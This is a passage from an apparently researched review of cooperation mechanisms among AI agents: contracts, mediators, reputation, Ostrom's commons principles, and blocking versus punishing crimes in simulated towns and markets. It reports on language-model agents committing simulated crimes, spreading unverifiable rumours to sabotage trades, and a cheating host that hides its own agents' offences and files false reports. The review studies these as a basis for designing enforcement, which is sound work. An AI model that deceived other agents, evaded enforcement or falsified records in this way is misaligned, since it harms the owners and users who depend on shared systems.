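| Reputation: partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation: earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The ranking depends on the game. Repetition did better than contracts or mediators in the trust game, and nearly all of the contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. In that game, two contributors earn only 1 point each if the third player defects, so a mediator has to require all three to delegate, which GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to do. A suitable contract makes contributing worthwhile even when another player defects.

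The agents were fairly good at designing these rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

However, some agents benefited much more than others, which the averages don't show. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than full cooperation would bring, because it gained from other agents' payments. Claude scored 0.56, and in the public goods game it earned less on average than if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", though its results in that game varied widely between runs.

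### Why reputation lagged

The models punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought little reward.

The models also departed from theory when future rounds became more likely. When agents playing the prisoner's dilemma saw only a partner's own record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% should have made a good reputation more valuable, but average earnings fell from 1.54 points to 1.32.

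Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for agents to understand than reputation or repetition. A contract states how the payoffs change, and delegating to a mediator is a single decision, whereas reputation and repetition require an agent to interpret a partner's history. The agents also had no way to agree on a norm for judging that history. The version with more history could have helped them tell justified defections from selfish ones, but it did worse, perhaps because the extra detail confused them.

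Tewolde stresses that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not families of mechanisms. Cooperation rose above 80% with RepuNet's written assessments, described earlier. RepuNet's agents had different instructions and played different games from CoopEval's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the design of a reputation system matters a lot.

### Why selection raised cooperation

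Tewolde and colleagues then asked what would happen if users moved to whichever models earned the most. They used replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. After 1,000 steps, normalised welfare had fallen to 0.02 without a mechanism, but had risen to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. They could not apply this method to reputation, because partners changed every round.

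The prisoner's dilemma shows why the direction reversed. Suppose a share *x* of the population cooperates and the rest always defect. Without a mechanism, cooperators earn 2*x* on average and defectors earn 1 + 2*x*, so defectors always earn one point more and spread. If the share *x* instead delegates to the mediator described above, those agents earn 2 points with each other and 1 with defectors, or 1 + *x* on average. Defectors earn 1, so delegating spreads from any starting share above zero.

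Repetition needs a larger initial share of cooperators. If there is an 80% chance of another round and a share *x* of the population plays grim trigger, those agents average 0.8 + 1.2*x* points a round, while agents that always defect average 1 + 0.4*x*. The cooperators score higher only if they make up more than a quarter of the population.

Selection can also remove the gains from exploiting others. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen was the second-highest earner in the original mix of models. As selection changed the mix, Qwen fell to second from last.

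But the near-perfect scores come from populations in which the models that used the mechanisms badly had become rare. They don't show that the mechanisms still work when a fixed share of agents is uncooperative. Selection on earnings also won't remove an agent whose owner profits from the damage it causes, because the owner will keep running it even if the agent itself loses money.

### What the theorems guarantee

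Tewolde and colleagues' version of the folk theorem, described earlier for repetition, also covers reputation, contracts and mediators. Contracts and mediators don't need future rounds. The cooperative equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning agents would be willing to carry out every threat it relies on. For reputation, this requires complete records that include partners' earlier partners, far more than the three rounds shown to the models.

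But defecting throughout remains an equilibrium. If an agent expects the others to reject a contract, for example, its own signature makes no difference. The theorem also gives the four mechanisms much the same guarantee, so it can't explain why their scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. It doesn't cover groups in which some members are faulty.

Christoffersen and colleagues had earlier proved the stronger result that *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the total payoff. The result requires that all agents see the full state of the game, that contracts can specify any payment needed, and that one agent makes a single offer which the others accept or reject.

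That agent also gets all the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could offer a contract that makes both agents cooperate but charges its partner 1 point for signing. The proposer then gets 3 points and the partner gets 1, which is what the partner would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if several agents can make proposals, though that might seem fairer.

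They also trained groups of two, four and eight reinforcement-learning agents to use contracts. In Cleanup, the contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed. This gave them a reason to do shared work, which a cap cannot do. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple where few others remained had to compensate the group. With a suitable training method, contracts raised total rewards above those of ordinary selfish learners in every test except Harvest with two agents, where the map was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way.

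### Contracts in code and in words

The simulator in those experiments made every payment automatically, so no agent could break a contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the form of an agreement matters for language models. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each started with chips of mostly one colour and often needed its partner to pay for some steps. Without a contract, agents broke 32% of their promises to pay.

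When the agents negotiated a contract that software then carried out, their combined reward rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each move, were less reliable. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in ordinary language.

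Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, so the terms were not the main problem. Neither kind covered quite enough, so the agents had to make further deals along the way. Agents with contracts in words proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as the other agents did, and when they turned one down, they usually cited the contract. A vague agreement can therefore do harm by making agents think they have already settled everything.

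### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen also tested a mediator in the 18-trader market described earlier, where fines by other traders did badly. Each trader produced one of three goods and needed the other two, and it could accept a partner's goods without delivering its own. The mediator did best of all the mechanisms.

Unlike the mediator in CoopEval, this one either carries out both sides of a trade or cancels it, and it charges nothing. If both traders delegate, neither can default, so it limits what a cheat can do instead of making cheating less profitable. It can also cancel a trade when only one side delegates, which would let an honest trader protect itself without its partner's consent.

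Ng and Shen ran eight versions of the market. In each, the 16 cheating programs arrived in three batches. The table gives the average points earned by the original traders, who could talk to each other in every version.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats among 34 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
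| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Fines by other traders | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of rule enforcement in a simulated society of AI agents, reports results that agree. Ng and Shen's table only partly supports their conclusion. Most of the gap between the mediator and the court existed before any cheats arrived. With talk alone, the traders' earnings fell by only 11% even when cheats made up nearly half the market, probably because traders remembered who had cheated them, so this was a fairly mild test of resilience. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once.

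Traders seldom used the court, although filing a complaint took only 1 point. If the complaint succeeded, the trader received 3 points and the offender lost 5. If it failed, the trader was fined 2 more points.

Contracts, the best mechanism in CoopEval, did worse here than talk alone. Traders had to negotiate a new contract for each deal, and they completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as traders that could only talk. Traders breached 21% of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The penalty was a flat 6 points, and each unit of a good a trader needed was worth 3 points, so a trader could still gain by breaching a large deal. A penalty that grew with the size of the deal, and one standing contract for all trades, might have worked better.

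Ng and Shen also tried to defeat the mediator with cheats run by a language model, rewriting their instructions six times. The most damaging version reduced honest traders' earnings by 13%. It discouraged them from trading with each other by citing a real trade and adding a claim about the partner's motives that nobody could check, but it didn't break the mediator's guarantee. But the first version had raised earnings by 14%, so some of these differences may be chance.

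### What contracts cannot observe or collect

Enforcing a contract that penalises defection requires identifying the defector. In the shared online service from the first section, a slowdown shows that some assistants have sent too many requests, but not which ones. The contract can't fine everybody, because its payments only move points from one member to another. The service would have to log requests by owner or hold an outside fund that everyone pays into.

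Some effort can't be measured, even when everyone knows which agent did what. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies whose agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it can't require this kind of effort. Suppose careful work takes 2.5 points from the agent that does it and gives 2 points to each of the two agents. The pair gains 1.5 points, but the agent that does the work loses 0.5, so a selfish agent will do the minimum.

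Huang and colleagues prove that no mechanism can remove such a loss if the mechanism can't distinguish the relevant situations and selfish agents would fail to choose the best action in at least one of them. Agents that care about others can avoid this loss. An agent that adds λ times the pair's total payoff to its own payoff will work carefully when 1.5λ > 0.5, or λ > 1/3. But Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is a way to verify who is prosocial.

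Payments must also be collectable. An agent with no credits can sign a contract, defect and pay nothing. A deposit solves this, because the platform already holds the credits when the agent defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit of 1.5 points per game would be enough. The agents also have to trust whoever holds the deposits or runs the mediator.

The agents in CoopEval were all instructed to maximise their own points, so the results are weak evidence about agents that try to do harm. In the two-player game, such an agent can refuse to sign or delegate, but a careful partner still gets 1 point. It can do more damage in a larger group, where one refusal may void a contract for everybody. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents and collusion among the open questions. A contract that keeps a group cooperating could also keep a cartel working together to overcharge its customers.

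At the lake, an outsider can undermine the contract without blocking it. If four agents promise each other to take 10 fish each, a fifth that hasn't signed can still take 30. The group could require every agent to sign and leave a deposit of more than 20 fish before it may fish. This would deter an agent that only wants more fish. An agent whose owner profits from an empty lake might forfeit the deposit and take 30 anyway, so the group would still need a gate that stops it at 10.

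## Do Ostrom's design principles carry over to AI agents?

Even if a lake has a contract, a deposit and a gate, someone must still decide who may fish, check the catches and settle disputes. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tended to share. The features that limit access and set quotas seem to carry over to AI agents fairly well, and better than those that depend on agents learning from penalties or trusting each other.

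### Eight features of lasting commons

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 later studies relevant to the principles. The field examples below come from it. The last column lists what each principle might mean for AI assistants that share an online service.

| Principle | Field example | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
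|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Fishing villages limit fishing mainly by keeping outsiders away | Only agents with a registered owner can send requests |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits that match contributions | Peruvian farmers get water according to their fields' needs, but in a drought every household gets a minimum | Request limits tighten when the server is busy, and owners who fund more capacity can use more |
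| 3. Collective choice | Water users in a Japanese district change their own daily rules | Owners, or agents acting for them, vote on the limits |
| 4. Monitoring by accountable monitors | Users of a Nepalese forest hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work | Owners can inspect the request log and replace whoever keeps it |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Of three Indian forest communities with graduated penalties on paper, only the successful one applied them strictly | A warning, then slower service, then suspension, then a ban |
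| 6. Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Irrigation communities in New Mexico share water under court agreements more than a century old | A quick automated appeal, with a person for hard cases |
| 7. A recognised right to organise | Projects in West Africa failed partly because they ignored existing local institutions | The platform respects limits that its users have agreed |
| 8. Nested layers | Large irrigation systems have an organisation for each branch of the canals | Each company divides a quota among its agents, and the companies negotiate the quotas |

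*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws similar parallels for communities that share data, models or computing power. But the members of those communities are people and organisations, so the parallels are weak evidence about whether agents can govern themselves.

### How well the principles held up

Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases. Where the reports gave enough detail, they noted whether a case had succeeded and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles into two parts each.

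| Condition | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
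| Monitors are users or accountable to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in successes than in failures, though for nested layers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The gap was widest for accountable monitors and for benefits that match contributions.

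These figures describe lasting institutions but don't show how to build one. About a quarter of the successful cases lacked graduated sanctions, and most of the failures had nested layers. Some of the conditions may also be effects rather than causes. One study of 95 Indian forests linked guards to forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

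Cox and colleagues therefore recommend treating the principles as probabilistic. They titled an earlier version of the review *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009). They are also unsure whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community, which matters for a service with thousands of agents.

### Turning the principles into software rules

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote Ostrom's first six principles as formal rules for software agents that draw on a common pool. They used the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. For example, when a monitor reports that an agent has taken too much, the agent's offence count rises by one. The head agent may then impose the penalty set for that count, which removes the offender's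 power to request resources. Pitt and colleagues met the seventh principle by including no outside authorities in the simulation, and left the eighth to later work.

Their rules separate what an agent is empowered to do from what it can physically do. A suspended member can't make a valid request, but any agent, including an outsider, can take from the pool without one.

The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders. The pool held up to 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps. Half of the outsiders took resources illicitly. In the harder tests, half of the members were also non-compliant and could take up to 20% more than their allocation, while 5% of members made honest mistakes. A member caught breaking the rules was suspended for 5 steps the first time, 10 the second and 15 the third, and expelled after that. The table shows the results of 100 runs per setting, with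 the total harvest as a share of the theoretical maximum over 500 steps.

| Members | Principles in force | What happened to the pool | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliant | 1 | Ran out after about 140 steps | 30% |
| | 1–2 | Lasted more than twice as long in a fifth of runs | 39% |
| | 1–3 | Lasted in every run | Almost 100% |
| | 1–4 | Ran out before step 150 in every run | 20% |
| Half non-compliant, plus honest mistakes | 1–3 | Ran out before step 140 in four-fifths of runs | 38% |
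| | 1–4 | Lasted in nearly every run, but most members were expelled | 50% |
| | 1–5 | Lasted in every run | 77% |
| | 1–6 | Lasted in nearly every run, with more members remaining | 79% |

Adding monitoring ruined the compliant group because the checks used too many units. The monitor checked 10% of members at each step and used 50 units per check, or 500 units in a full group. The group would lose about as much if 50 members each took a fifth more than a typical request of 50 units. Checking only 1% of members did little harm to a compliant group. But when half of the members were non-compliant and nobody made honest mistakes, checking 1% caught too few of them, and the harvest was 37% of the maximum, compared with 65% under the more frequent checks. A group therefore needs some idea of how many members are non-compliant before it can decide how many to check.

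Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions, a stronger claim than their results support. Adding collective choice produced a large gain, but it also changed how often the allocation method was chosen. With collective choice, members voted on the method at every step. Without it, an outside body chose the method by the same process, but only every 50 steps. The gain may have come from more frequent updates rather than from voting.

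Graduated sanctions worked partly because the programs could become more compliant after a penalty. An agent that ignored penalties and took too much at every step would be caught for the fourth time after about 40 active steps on average. A pool of 10,000 units can absorb the 400 or so extra units the agent could have taken by then, but at the lake even a single warning would come too late.

### Language models that set their own norms

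Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishery around several of Ostrom's ideas and ran it with both simple programs and language models. Ten villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. After fishing, the remaining stock *R* grows by

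*r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/300).

The stock grows fastest when 150 fish remain, adding 45 fish a round in the rich setting (*r* = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh setting (*r* = 0.2). At that level, each villager can take an average of 4.5 fish a round indefinitely in the rich setting and 1.5 in the harsh one. Villagers also have to eat a fixed amount. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so fishing too little can also end it.

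The prompts don't explain how fish regrow or how effort turns into a catch. The models have to infer both from each villager's effort and total payoff. Gupta and colleagues hid these rules because a model might otherwise recall the answer to a familiar game from its training.

Each villager can give up some of its payoff to punish another. It can also learn from villagers that are doing well, revise its strategy and propose a norm for the community. The villagers vote on the proposals, and all of them see the winning text in the next round. Only the villagers' punishments enforce the norm. The simple programs follow the same steps with numbers. They tend to copy villagers with higher payoffs, and the norm is the median of the catch limits they propose.

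Cooperation among the programs declined faster when Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds. But according to their parameter table, punishers lost nothing by punishing, so these programs had no reason to leave punishment to others. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh setting, and mixed groups lasted longest in the rich one.

Gupta and colleagues then tested seven language models, with every villager in a society running the same model. Altruistic villagers started with instructions such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with instructions such as "Take as much as you can before others do". A society's villagers were all altruistic, all selfish or half of each. The researchers ran each setting ten times, with up to 50 rounds per run.

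In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, especially when its starting instructions were selfish. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds with either selfish or altruistic instructions. Smaller models often did better with selfish instructions, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. In the harsh setting, the three larger models lasted longer with altruistic instructions, while the smaller ones collapsed early with either kind. Only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from each other in that setting.

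The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival in the rich setting, compared with 2% for the mix of starting instructions. But the villagers could rewrite their strategies every round, whereas an owner can keep an agent selfish, so a selfish minority may still be harmful.

The norms help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well. In one example, its villagers started by recommending full effort but cut this to 0.6 by round 10. By round 40 they had added a common fund, and by round 50 penalties and extra help for two villagers at risk. GPT-4o's villagers also started at full effort but took until round 30 to reach 0.6.

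Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the system removed, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither social learning nor a vote, 17.6 with social learning alone and 27.1 with the vote alone. When societies started out selfish, the vote alone raised the average to 38.2 rounds, perhaps because learning from the highest earners had spread overfishing. GPT-4o societies gained much less, lasting 16.7 rounds with the vote alone. None of these comparisons removed punishment, so they can't show whether it helped the language models.

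### Which principles the experiments cover

Collective choice has the most evidence behind it. Agents voted in this fishery, and in Rehm's experiment they wrote their own laws, though any benefit from those laws appeared only where fish were plentiful. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) summarises research finding that people comply better with rules their group makes for itself than with identical rules from outside. Neither fishery experiment tests whether this is also true of language models.

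Both studies partly tested the fit between rules and local conditions by putting agents in rich and poor fisheries. Neither varied whether benefits matched contributions, a principle that had some of the strongest support in field studies.

Peer sanctions have mostly done badly, including in Teo's experiments. However, Teo's agents chose their own fines instead of following a scale that rises with repeat offences, so the result is weak evidence about *graduated* sanctions. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) analyses graduated sanctions in the prisoner's dilemma, but only in theory. Ruan and Zhang describe a more encouraging result from Dante's 2025 replication of one of Ostrom's laboratory experiments. Language-model agents reached full efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but they failed when they could only talk, although talking alone had helped people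 considerably.

Most experiments assume boundaries and monitoring. Membership is usually fixed, and agents often see accurate records of everyone's conduct without having to collect them. These experiments therefore leave out who supervises the monitor, even though successful and failed field cases differed most in whether monitors were accountable. GovSim's test with a selfish newcomer showed why boundaries matter, but it didn't test whether agents could maintain them.

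Low-cost dispute resolution has been tested at least once, through the court in Ng and Shen's simulated market. Traders rarely used the court, but this is weak evidence against courts in general because the fine for a failed complaint may have deterred them.

Most of these simulations also assume the right to organise, because they contain no outside authority that could overrule the agents. With AI agents, designers have more reason to limit this principle than any other. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, argue that the people a digital institution affects should have a say in changing its rules. For AI agents, those people include the agents' owners and anyone else who depends on the resource. In AgentCity, agents write the rules for particular tasks, but only humans can change the foundational rules.

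Nested layers are the hardest principle to test in groups of five or ten. Both Pitt and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues leave them to future work. AgentCity has three tiers of rules, and Ruan and Zhang preregistered an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, enough for layers to matter. Human programmers already develop the Linux operating system in layers. As Zhou and Ianchenko describe, contributors send changes to the maintainer of one part of the system, who passes the good ones on to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder. Torvalds could not review the work of more than 6,000 contributors a year by himself.

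### Copies, speed and missing history

AI agents can be copied, replaced overnight or given new instructions, unlike the farmers Ostrom studied. A first warning teaches an agent something only if the same agent comes back and remembers it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. It assumes that agents may keep no memory between tasks and lose little socially when others disapprove, so sanctions can't rely on deterrence alone.

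The sanctions also limit the damage an agent can do. They escalate from warnings to slower access, suspension and a ban, and all but the warnings restrict an agent even if it has forgotten its earlier offences. They also alert the owner to the problem, and an agent without a memory can look up its own record. This keeps Ostrom's graduated sanctions but relies less on the offender changing its behaviour in response.

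A ban on an AI agent has to apply to its owner too, or the owner can replace the agent with a fresh copy. Linux maintainers faced a similar problem in 2021, when researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted faulty code. The project banned everyone with an email address from the university and decided to remove the university's earlier contributions. This made it harder for the researchers to return under other names, but it also punished people who had done nothing wrong.

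Speed also makes AI agents harder to monitor. An assistant that sends 100 requests a second can send 6,000 before a once-a-minute check catches it. If it loses access only when caught a fourth time, it can send 24,000. Software can check every request, but Frey and colleagues warn that code applies rules literally and copes badly with situations its designers didn't foresee. Automated monitoring therefore makes a good appeals process more important.

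The lack of a shared history may be the hardest problem to solve, because an assistant created for a single task has no social ties to other agents. Cox and colleagues see the principles mainly as conditions under which people can build trust and reciprocity, and some critics think that social ties matter more than the rules. One pair of critics attributes the successes Ostrom documented to community members' vulnerability to one another, and a study of Indonesian fisheries credits trust, legitimacy and transparency.

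However, the agents' owners can form such ties. A dozen companies that share a service for years could develop the kind of relationship Ostrom described, even if they replace their agents every week, but thousands of anonymous users probably could not.

### Do the principles leave out values?

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that Ostrom's principles assume shared values without explaining how members acquire them. Children in a village grow up with local ideas about fair shares, but agents from competing developers may have no such common background. Ruan draws instead on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that a society must preserve and pass on its values as well as secure resources, pursue goals and coordinate its members.

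Ruan treats the two frameworks as complements, and AgentCity uses Ostrom's principles to evaluate its own design. Training may also give agents some of the norms that people get from their upbringing. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, agents' norms at the end of a run depended more on the model than on whether the agents had started out altruistic or selfish. Agents based on Claude held very similar norms, while the norms of agents based on Llama models varied more. But each simulated society used a single model, so the results don't show whether agents from different developers would converge on shared values.

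Shared values would not restrain an agent that only pretends to hold them. Ruan accepts that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and concludes that enforcement has to work without the agents' goodwill.

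## Is it better to block violations than to punish them, and what if the enforcer cheats?

If enforcement can't rely on goodwill, software can block a forbidden action, or the group can punish the agent afterwards. *Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, compared these approaches in four studies. Blocking stopped every crime it covered, while punishment barely affected the worst offender. But a dishonest enforcer could defeat both approaches.

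The researchers were testing their own technology. Two of them designed the shared-record protocol used in the studies, and all three designed its rule system. To limit bias, they registered their predictions before the main runs, reported every run and published their code and data.

### Blocking and punishing in the same town

The studies used a rebuilt version of the simulated town from *Emergence World* (2026). All ten agents ran the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because a Grok town had been the most violent in the original simulation. Each simulated hour, every agent took a turn and could choose from 39 actions, such as talking, working and voting. Four were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. One agent, Anchor, had a profile with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations".

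To block crimes, the researchers made every action a signed entry in a record and had software check each entry against a short set of rules before the action took effect. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes how each party can check entries against such rules without trusting anyone else's software. In the first three studies, however, a single honest program did all the checking.

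The first study ran each setting three times. With blocking, there were no crimes, and the software refused 87 attempts, 73 of them by Anchor. Signing every action without refusing any made little difference. Those runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 when there was no record. One of the three towns with blocking still collapsed, because its agents ran out of energy.

The rules could also allow a limited number of each crime, and no run exceeded its limits. This is closer to what a shared online service needs, which is to cap requests rather than ban them. In one of these runs, agents that had used up their quota for intimidation switched to punching, so a rule has to cover the obvious substitutes for what it limits.

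The second study made crime more rewarding and added punishment. Punching or intimidating another agent raised the offender's Influence, a score that determined its pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report crimes. In one version, the chance that a report was proven equaled the rate at which that type of crime leads to legal action in New South Wales (49% for intimidation and 21% for theft). In the other, a report was proven whenever the software found the signed entry for the crime.

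Agents in the second study had to walk to a police station to make a report, and few did. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere. The table gives totals over five runs per setting, with each run lasting three simulated days in the second study and two in the third.

| Enforcement | Second study: crimes | Second study: reports (proven) | Third study: crimes | Third study: reports (proven) |
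|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 3 (0) | – | – |
| Punishment, proof from witnesses | 267 | 43 (17) | 154 | 50 (21) |
| Punishment, proof from the signed record | 260 | 11 (11) | 118 | 39 (36) |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In the second study, towns with punishment had more crime than towns with no enforcement. This could easily be chance, since the five runs with a signed record ranged from 2 crimes to 123. The third study was a fairer test because agents reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and the three reports it failed to prove didn't match any actual crime. Towns with the record had less crime in four of the five pairs of runs. But their agents were also told in the prompt that a reported crime was always proven, which may have deterred them as much as the proof did.

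### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin calculated whether an agent would gain by intimidating another. The offender gained 80 Influence from the crime and lost 210 if a report was proven. If victims and witnesses report a third of crimes and the record proves every report, the expected penalty is about 69, so the offender still gains 11 on average. If the proof comes from witnesses instead, the expected penalty is 34 and the average gain is 46.

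Even with the better proof that the signed record provided, crime remained profitable, though only narrowly. It would have become unprofitable if agents had reported more than 38% of offences, or if the penalty had been above about 240. The study therefore can't show how these agents would have behaved if crime had reliably left them worse off.

Anchor would probably have continued anyway. It committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study (86%) and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict that its profile instructed it to seek. In another test in the second study, removing the effects of Influence didn't clearly change the amount of crime. Anchor therefore resembles the agent at the lake that is indifferent to penalties.

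The other nine agents may have responded more. They committed 28 crimes when proof came from witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. The researchers credit these agents with the whole reduction in crime, but their totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. Anchor therefore accounts for more than half of the overall drop, although its crimes fell by only 15%, compared with 61% for the others. The researchers also cite contrary evidence from *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated legal society in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed the punishment would be harsher. Because Anchor is a single agent whose profile rewards conflict, it is a hard but narrow test of deterrence.

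The penalty also left offenders free to act, since Anchor could commit another crime an hour later. These studies therefore compare blocking with something like a fine, not with suspension or expulsion. The automatic regulator in Ng and Shen's simulated market warned traders that cheated repeatedly, then fined them 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally suspended them from trading for three rounds. Under this regulator, the original traders' earnings held steady as cheats arrived. But it also flagged any trader that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, so it could penalise an honest trader that nobody wanted to deal with.

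Another drawback of punishment is that, unlike blocking, it depends on agents being willing to report crimes. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The researchers call this retribution, though some of it may be coincidence, since Anchor attacked so often that it would have hit some of its accusers anyway. Either way, the risk of being attacked encourages second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the reporting to others.

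### What blocking can't cover

Blocking works only on harms that someone can specify in advance and that software can recognise. The rules in these studies could check which action an agent chose, who the agent was and how often it had done the same thing before, but not whether a permitted message was a lie. In Ng and Shen's market, attackers spread the rumours described earlier and made tempting offers they never meant to honour, which cut trades between honest traders by 28.5% over 50 rounds.

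Blocking can also prevent useful acts, such as the emergency speeding described earlier, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that it reduces agents' autonomy. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin didn't measure what honest agents lost. Their strictest rule removed only 4 of the 39 actions, all crimes, so honest agents probably lost little. As a rough guide to the loss in other settings, they cite CaMeL, a security system that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. An agent solved 84% of the tasks in a benchmark without any defence, 77% with CaMeL, and 67% with CaMeL under a stricter policy.

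They recommend blocking the actions that must never happen and punishing those that software can't refuse in advance, with a signed record to back the punishment. This seems sensible for the shared online service too. The server can refuse requests above a fixed limit, and the group can investigate agents that stay under it but make needless requests.

### When the host cheats

The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had four agents, including Anchor, and A and B had three each. In some runs, C hosted the platform, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other runs, each organisation checked every action itself. An action took effect only if both organisations other than the acting agent's own accepted it, and a report was proven only if both organisations other than the accused agent's own found the crime in the record.

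The researchers then programmed C to cheat in three ways. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and every four hours filed a false report against a random agent of A or B. The table gives totals over five runs per setting.

| Who checked actions | Crimes | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
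| Every organisation, no cheating | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Every organisation, C tries to cheat | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host worked as well as the shared record. The dishonest host let Anchor commit 71 crimes, 39 of them against other agents of its own organisation. It rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes and sanctioned innocent agents 55 times. When every organisation did its own checks, the same cheating achieved nothing, because C never made the final decision on its own agents' actions or on its accusations against others.

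As the researchers acknowledge, these results follow almost directly from the rules, so the study mainly shows that the design works as intended. It didn't test the most obvious way to abuse the shared record, which is for C to refuse everything that the agents of A and B try to do. C could have done this because every action needs approval from both other organisations, but in the experiment it applied the rules to those agents honestly.

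A fourth organisation would remove this veto if each action needed approval from any two of the three organisations that don't own the agent. A single dishonest organisation then couldn't get a forbidden action approved, because it has only one vote, and it couldn't block a permitted one, because the honest organisations can supply two. If two of the four are dishonest, they can again approve each other's accusations or block an honest organisation's agents.

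Even when every organisation runs checks, they must still trust whoever carries out their decisions. The program that ran the town did this faithfully, but in a real service the server's owner could ignore the decisions, and the record would be proof of the cheating but wouldn't prevent it. The agents also had no way to attack the record. Every organisation holds a copy of every entry, so any private information in the record reaches all of them.

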